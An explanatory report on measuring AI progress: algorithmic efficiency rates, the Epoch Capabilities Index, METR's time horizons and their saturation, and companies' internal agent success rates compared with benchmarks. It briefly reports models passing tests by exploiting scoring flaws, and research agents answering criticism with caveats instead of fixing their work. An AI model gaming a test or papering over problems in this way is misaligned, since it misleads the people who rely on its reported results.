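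The price per completed task would be a better guide than the price per token, but Zhu cannot tell whether it rose or fell, because the token counts all come from July and August 2026 and don't show how token use changed before then. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, withdraws an earlier result on this point. Zhu's data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score in Emberson and Roodman's study. The 1.7× and 13× figures can therefore both be right, because the first describes list prices across the market and the second describes the best deal available to a buyer willing to switch models constantly.

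### Which rate to use

The choice between these figures can change a forecast more than any dispute over compute. If algorithmic progress were 20× a year instead of 3×, effective compute would grow 100× a year instead of 15×. The higher figure is suitable for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, but not for predicting the best model of 2028, because much of the gain comes from imitating existing models. For frontier models, the evidence fits a rate of around 3× a year reasonably well, though post-training may justify a higher estimate and the bias Whitfill describes may justify a lower one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithmic gains depend on scale, that rate will last only as long as compute keeps growing.

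This uncertainty also affects the debate about AI systems that improve their own algorithms. Tadepalli modeled whether such a process would accelerate without more chips and found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's central value of 2.5× a year is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which, from Gundlach and colleagues, covers only the small remainder of progress that does not depend on scale. The average therefore mixes that remainder with figures for total progress, which is a different quantity.

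The table shows what each estimate measures. Each rate is the factor by which the requirement falls in a year. Ranges are the intervals each source gives, converted to annual rates where necessary.

| Estimate by | What it measures | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a fixed accuracy on images | from 2012 | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
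| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | about 3× (2× to 6×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on training | Gain over an LSTM as compute grows | 2012–2023 | about 2.1× in total, 1.1× without the scale-dependent part |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress in MMLU-Pro scores for a given training compute | 2023–2024 | about 3.5× |
| Epoch AI, from its Capabilities Index | Training compute for a fixed index score, without distilled models | to 2025 | 6× (2× to 50×) |
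| Ho | Best guess for all training, including post-training | recent years | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Scher | Catch-up: least training compute for a fixed index score | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (average) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Price of a fixed score on open models, after hardware gains | to 2025 | about 3× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost of a fixed benchmark score, hardware included | 2023–2026 | 13× |
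| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (1.1× to 2.4×) |

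## What do capability benchmarks show over several years?

Forecasters care about growth in effective compute because it should make models more capable. They usually check whether it has by looking at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can mark automatically. Benchmarks are useful for ranking models from the same year but poor for tracking long-run progress, because a percentage score has a floor and a ceiling.

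Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and its benchmark score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This S-shaped curve passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty and flattens out on both sides. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, the scores are:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | |
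| 1 | 1 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 6 | 95% | 7 points |

Ability rose at a constant rate throughout, but the score barely changed at first, then rose from 27% to 73% in two years, then leveled off. This plateau is called saturation, and it occurs when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Two more years of progress would raise the score from 95% to 99%, a difference that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide.

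The same year of progress can look very different on two benchmarks, depending on how high scores already are. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that, over roughly the first ten months of 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond. The first score quintupled, while the second rose by about an eighth. The contrast is much smaller on the logistic scale, where the gains are 1.8 and 0.6 units, though even these figures are not strictly comparable because each benchmark has its own scale.

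The flat start comes partly from how people build benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that the best models of the time got wrong, so low early scores were guaranteed. When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one. Scores do not carry over, so forecasters cannot extrapolate them to tests that nobody has written yet. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a forecaster in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition by a couple of years but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

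### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating a single scale of capability from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores climb as capability rises, and it is shallow for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions. A program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. The formula contains no dates and no compute, so any trend over time has to come from the data.

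Results from models tested on several benchmarks place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The latest model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. That is four units above the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

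The example also shows that small errors in scores near a test's ceiling can produce large differences in estimated capability. If the newer model had scored 92% on the easy test instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be 2.4, and the estimates for the hard benchmark and the latest model would also rise by 0.4. Having many overlapping models reduces the problem. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with three scores or fewer. Estimates for the newest benchmarks remain the least reliable. Few models do well on them, so the fit probably overstates their difficulty.

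The data determine only relative positions, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit is then the improvement that would raise a WinoGrande score from 50% to 73%. It is also roughly the gap between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, at 2.65. On this scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

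The public index rescales scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. At 0.55 units a year, the index should rise by about 13 to 16 points annually, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a score of 166. That is a gain of 16 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5, about what the long-run trend implied. Two models are too few to establish a rate reliably, and the comparison excludes unreleased models. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

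A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on a test that involves interpreting images. The narrower indices that Epoch AI now publishes show similar differences. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore change which model leads, and a developer can gain points by concentrating on the benchmarks in the index.

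### Measuring tasks by the time people need

An index score of 166 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because it expresses ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related fields:

- 66 tiny tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script
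- 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, such as finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- 7 machine-learning research problems of eight hours each

The tiny tasks are there for the sake of old models like GPT-2, which would fail everything else.

Kwa and colleagues paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and collected more than 800 timings, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had no timings and estimated the length themselves. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

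probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In the data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). With that β, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 12% on 20-hour tasks.

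METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The later steps of a long task depend on what happened earlier, so a thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a 1,000-hour task. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

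Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws a practical rule from the two series that a model two doublings later will do 80% of the time what a model can do half the time now.

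The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for models relative to their length, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate will hardly change. The trend also held in several checks. Models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, but improved on them about as quickly. The horizon also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, though it doubled about every 70 days, perhaps because that benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code.

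The ECI tracks the time horizon closely. A straight-line fit from capability to the logarithm of the horizon explains 85% of the variation, and on that fit, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. Some correlation would be expected even if the two measures were unrelated, because both rose over the same years.

### A faster rate, and tasks that run out

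In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, with an interval from 107 to 161. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

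| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

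Part of the faster rate came from changing the tasks. The new suite lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so the two suites measure slightly different trends. But the old suite also showed a faster rate for recent models, so the change of tasks cannot fully explain it.

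A forecast depends heavily on which period of the same chart it extrapolates from. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours to a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes five doublings. A model would reach that level in July 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, in September 2027 if it takes 131 days, and in February 2027 if it takes 89 days.

By early 2026, METR's task suite was running out of hard tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Lee (2026) explains why the interval is so wide in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that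 it can't. If the model succeeds at some of the hardest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but hardly limit how long it could be. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at around 16 hours, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to talk of a broken chart, arguing that the suite was exhausted only at the 50% success level and still had plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. This is correct for 80%, where the old suite stayed informative for longer. The argument is less helpful at very high reliability, because an accurate 99% horizon would need many more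 short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones could change the result.

METR then wrote harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The time horizon may therefore be growing quickly for work that software can check, yet be a poor measure of progress on work that needs judgement.

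### Has progress accelerated?

A line that steepens after 2024 could reflect a lasting change or a few unusually good models. Ho and colleagues had already looked for a break in the ECI data and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. They recommended using it only to flag cases for further study.

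Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a stronger test. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, ranging from one that accelerates very gently to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

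A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore used cross-validation, which tests each curve on data not used to fit it. The analysts fitted the curves to models released up to a certain date, measured their prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways to check that their conclusions did not depend on how they selected models. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of three companies. A third was designed to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

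Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

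There is therefore good evidence that something changed in 2024, but the rate of progress since then is still uncertain. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. Their forecasts are similar for the next six months but differ enormously over five years, because a straight line continues at a constant, faster pace while a hyperbola keeps getting steeper. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models before any had come out.

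The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. At about the same time, developers began to spend more compute on each answer, use more reinforcement learning, and train models to reason in writing, so their effects are hard to separate. Software can check answers to the mathematics and programming benchmarks behind the three accelerating measures, which also makes such tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

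Figures that OpenAI published in late 2026 support the idea that the later stages of training were responsible. They give the error (L in the scaling law) of its base models, which are models before post-training. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this error differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but has improved considerably since, starting with GPT-5.3. A forecaster who tracked only this error would have seen almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI and the time horizon rose quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the error depends on how a model divides text into tokens and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nonetheless proposes the error as a standard measure for comparing companies.

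### How far the measures can mislead

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the training data, so that a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. To limit this, METR keeps some of its tasks private and uses only computing providers that promise not to store them. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a small set of changes to METR's own code, which no model could have seen. Models did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the time an outside contractor needed, but worse than predicted when it was based on the time the code's maintainers needed, who were 5 to 18 times faster. Contamination therefore does not seem to explain the long horizons, but a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours.

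Developers can train models on problems similar to a benchmark's even when its questions are secret. This training improves real skills as well as scores, but no benchmark can show how far the improvement extends beyond the kind of task it contains. The contrast between WeirdML and the other measures suggests that this wider improvement can be limited. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons far exceed what models manage on research work inside AI companies.

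Models can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR looks for such runs, and human reviewers rescore them. The 2026 update removed or rewrote tasks that made this too easy.

The human timings are another weak point, especially for long tasks. METR had real timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the 2026 suite, and estimated the rest. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the people who provided the timings were too few and too similar to METR's circle to represent software engineers. This is a serious objection to any particular horizon but a weaker one to the trend, because people who are uniformly too slow or too fast would shift every model's horizon by the same factor.

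ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. In every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, the public data cannot rule out one error. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons of recent models would be growing faster than the chart shows.

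METR's estimates have also changed with its task suite and fitting procedure. It gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2.3 hours on the old suite and 3.6 hours on the new one. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how the fitting procedure keeps parameters from taking extreme values, and by April Lee was quoting GPT-5's horizon as three hours. METR also cannot test every model, and by mid-2026 its chart had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap between points on the chart may only reflect which models METR had time to test.

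More basically, the logistic fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with task length from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

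Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so some of the growth in their time horizons during that period probably took little improvement in capability. The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, which came where difficulty does rise with task length. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Every extrapolation to tasks that take weeks or months depends on whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate, which is unknown.

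## Do benchmark trends describe real work?

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only the kind of task in the test suite. When the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI pointed out that people were still writing their own emails, though most emails take less than an hour to write. Slow adoption could explain some of this, but the tests may also overstate what models can do outside them. Outsiders had little data on this until autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI agents finish the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them.

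### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that success rates generally rose between January and July on the tasks its research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

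This analysis counted tasks as successes even if a human helped. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because agents succeed much less often without it.

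In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's own examples with further figures from the same update, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

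| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Because success rates vary this much between tasks, the overall rate depends heavily on what researchers ask for. If they split their requests evenly between monitoring runs and writing serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to 70% of requests, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the models. OpenAI warns that a change of this kind may explain part of the increase since March. But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were handing over more high-level tasks and longer ones, which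 could hold the rate down.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In November 2026, Ramez Naam used these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. Naam estimated that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Estimates from benchmarks were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer.

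Those longer horizons are estimates based on the ECI, not direct measurements by METR. They use a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the OpenAI comparison extends the rule more than one doubling beyond that. An error of five index points would double or halve the gap.

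Naam also makes a comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete by more than 100×. However, it describes unusually fast progress on a METR-style scale, and, as Naam acknowledges, the group expected real work to lag behind benchmarks. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether the benchmark trend itself is wrong.

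The 16-minute figure is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. Naam raised it because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the tools that agents use sometimes fail. He says that uncertainty about this adjustment does not change the overall conclusions much. The existence of a gap does seem safe, but its size at 80% success is very sensitive to such failures. Suppose a fraction f of tasks fail however good the model is. METR's formula then becomes

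probability of success = (1 − f) × σ(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the horizon the model would have without those failures and t is the length of the task. The table applies this to a model with a true 80% horizon of one hour and a true 50% horizon of five hours, a typical ratio in METR's data.

| Tasks that fail regardless of ability | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
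| 0% | 60 minutes | 5.0 hours |
| 5% | 43 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10% | 27 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 15% | 12 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 20% | none | 2.8 hours |

If agents would fail a fifth of all requests regardless of length, they can't succeed more than 80% of the time even on the shortest tasks. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted. If a tenth of the tasks in Google's data were failures of this kind, correcting for them would cut the 41× gap to about 18×.

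### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's most important claim for forecasters is that the gap is widening. Google DeepMind published data for only one period, so the claim depends on OpenAI's data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. But at one doubling every four months, the benchmark horizon would have doubled only once in that time, and a change in which tasks researchers delegated could hide much of a single doubling.

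The success rates that OpenAI gives for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. Treat each group of tasks as having a single length, the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

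By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, a rate that would double it every 19 months. Agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Naam's finding therefore holds at the success level he chose but largely disappears at the other level METR reports.

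The 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to draw it. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. OpenAI divided its tasks into several length groups, so Naam had more data than these two points. But the check suggests that growth in real-work horizons was uneven rather than uniformly slow.

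The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on METR's updated chart, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that horizon is measured at METR's usual 50% level, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above.

### Differences in timing and grading

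Part of the 33× gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times, which METR acknowledges are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. On METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. Dividing the gap by those figures reduces it to between 1.8× and 6.6×.

Naam accepts that familiarity could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of 3.3× at OpenAI and 4.1× at Google. But this correction holds only if the companies' estimates describe people who already know the project. In its September post, OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. If that human is a newcomer, familiarity explains none of the gap. OpenAI also estimated this time rather than measuring it, and if its estimates are consistently half the true figure, the true gap is half as large.

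Grading also differs, because software scores METR's tasks, while a researcher needs a result that is good enough to use. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software checks it. Maintainers would reject half of the passing work on SWE-bench Verified. If reviewers rejected the same share of METR's passing work, regardless of task length, agents would never reach 80% success on any task. Stricter grading could therefore explain whatever familiarity does not. The benchmark would then be consistent with the company data, but this would still support Naam's view that the benchmark overstates how much usable work an agent can do.

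Task selection also makes the comparison harder. Researchers choose what to delegate and have little reason to hand over work they expect an agent to fail at, so the success rate is higher than it would be for research work in general. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes would raise it further if many of them had failed. But researchers often make vague requests because they expect to clarify them later, and a measure of unaided work counts the need for clarification against the agent.

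METR had warned about much of this before the companies published their data. Its original paper, in a passage Witkin quotes, listed systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks must be scorable by software, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. METR draws the narrower conclusion that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam's gap of one and a half orders of magnitude fits within that range.

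An agent can also be valuable well below 80% reliability. If checking its work takes ten minutes, a researcher may accept a 46% chance of saving three hours. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Hypothetical answers from people who build these systems are weak evidence of productivity, but they suggest that a 16-minute horizon at 80% success understates how useful the agents are.

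### How much a gap delays the trend

A large gap may matter little if both horizons grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues made this argument in their original paper, predicting that in under a decade agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise argues that models should reach the same level on messy tasks later, since they have improved on those tasks about as quickly.

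A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark horizon in 20 months. With the 41× gap, this would take 21 months, and with a 100× gap, 27 months. At the faster rate that METR found for models since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it would take 15 months with the 33× gap. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can overcome such gaps quickly, so his claim about slower growth matters more than the gap.

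If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every d months, starting five doublings behind. If the benchmark horizon reaches a given length in s months, the real-work horizon will reach it later by

delay = 5d + s × (d/4 − 1)

When d is 4, the second term vanishes and the delay is always 20 months. When d is 8, the delay is 40 months plus another month for every month until the benchmark gets there. Starting from Naam's figures in October 2026, the benchmark's 80% horizon would grow from nearly nine hours to a month of work (167 hours) by March 2028. The date for real work, starting at 16 minutes, depends on how quickly its horizon doubles:

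| Doubling time for real work | Real work reaches one month | Delay after the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 | 1.7 years |
| 5 months | August 2030 | 2.5 years |
| 8 months | December 2032 | 4.8 years |
| 12 months | January 2036 | 7.9 years |
| 19 months | mid-2041 | 13 years |

The five-month and 19-month rows use the growth rates calculated above for 50% and 80% success. A forecaster who needs agents to be dependable could therefore expect month-long tasks more than a decade later than one who assumes that reliability will soon catch up. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, cannot show which forecaster is right.

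Evidence from other fields also shows that growth rates differ. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year, and at that rate a gap of five doublings would take more than eight years to close. The finding that performance improves as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones is also limited because, as Todd notes, none of the tasks was as messy as original research.

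Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This is a reason to expect slower growth on such work. Kinniment and colleagues found weak results on tasks requiring judgement, which fits this explanation. At OpenAI, agents did very little high-level planning between January and August, although researchers used them for more of every other kind of work.

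AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test much closer to real research. A team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When automated reviews pointed out serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent.

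The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two cases are also too few to give a success rate. But the method avoids a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, because the agents could not have found the answers in their training data or online. If researchers repeat it with new papers and later models, they could measure how fast agents improve at open-ended research, the rate required for the delay calculation.

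## Why can progress look slow up close while the gains add up?

People who work on AI every day see failed experiments, agents that stop before finishing their tasks, and problems nobody knows how to solve. Charts of the same work show effective compute growing roughly 15× a year and time horizons doubling every few months. Several mechanisms could explain this contrast. Psychologists and economists have tested some of them well, though mostly outside AI, while others are plausible guesses. The history of self-driving cars suggests that people who see the difficulties are sometimes right to expect slow progress.

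### Small gains compound

If algorithms become 3× more efficient in a year, they improve by 9.6% a month, or 2.1% a week. Twenty changes averaging 5.6% each would produce the same yearly gain. If nine in ten experiments fail, finding those twenty changes takes about 200 experiments. A researcher who runs ten of them can expect one success that year and has a 35% chance of none.

Even successful changes are hard to detect. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a 5.6% gain in efficiency lowers the removable part of a model's error by only 0.8%. Training runs with identical settings also give slightly different results because they start from different random numbers. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1%, a team would have to train about twelve models with the change and twelve without it before the improvement reached twice its standard error. Small experiments also understate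 the gains from scale-dependent innovations, which help mainly in large runs.

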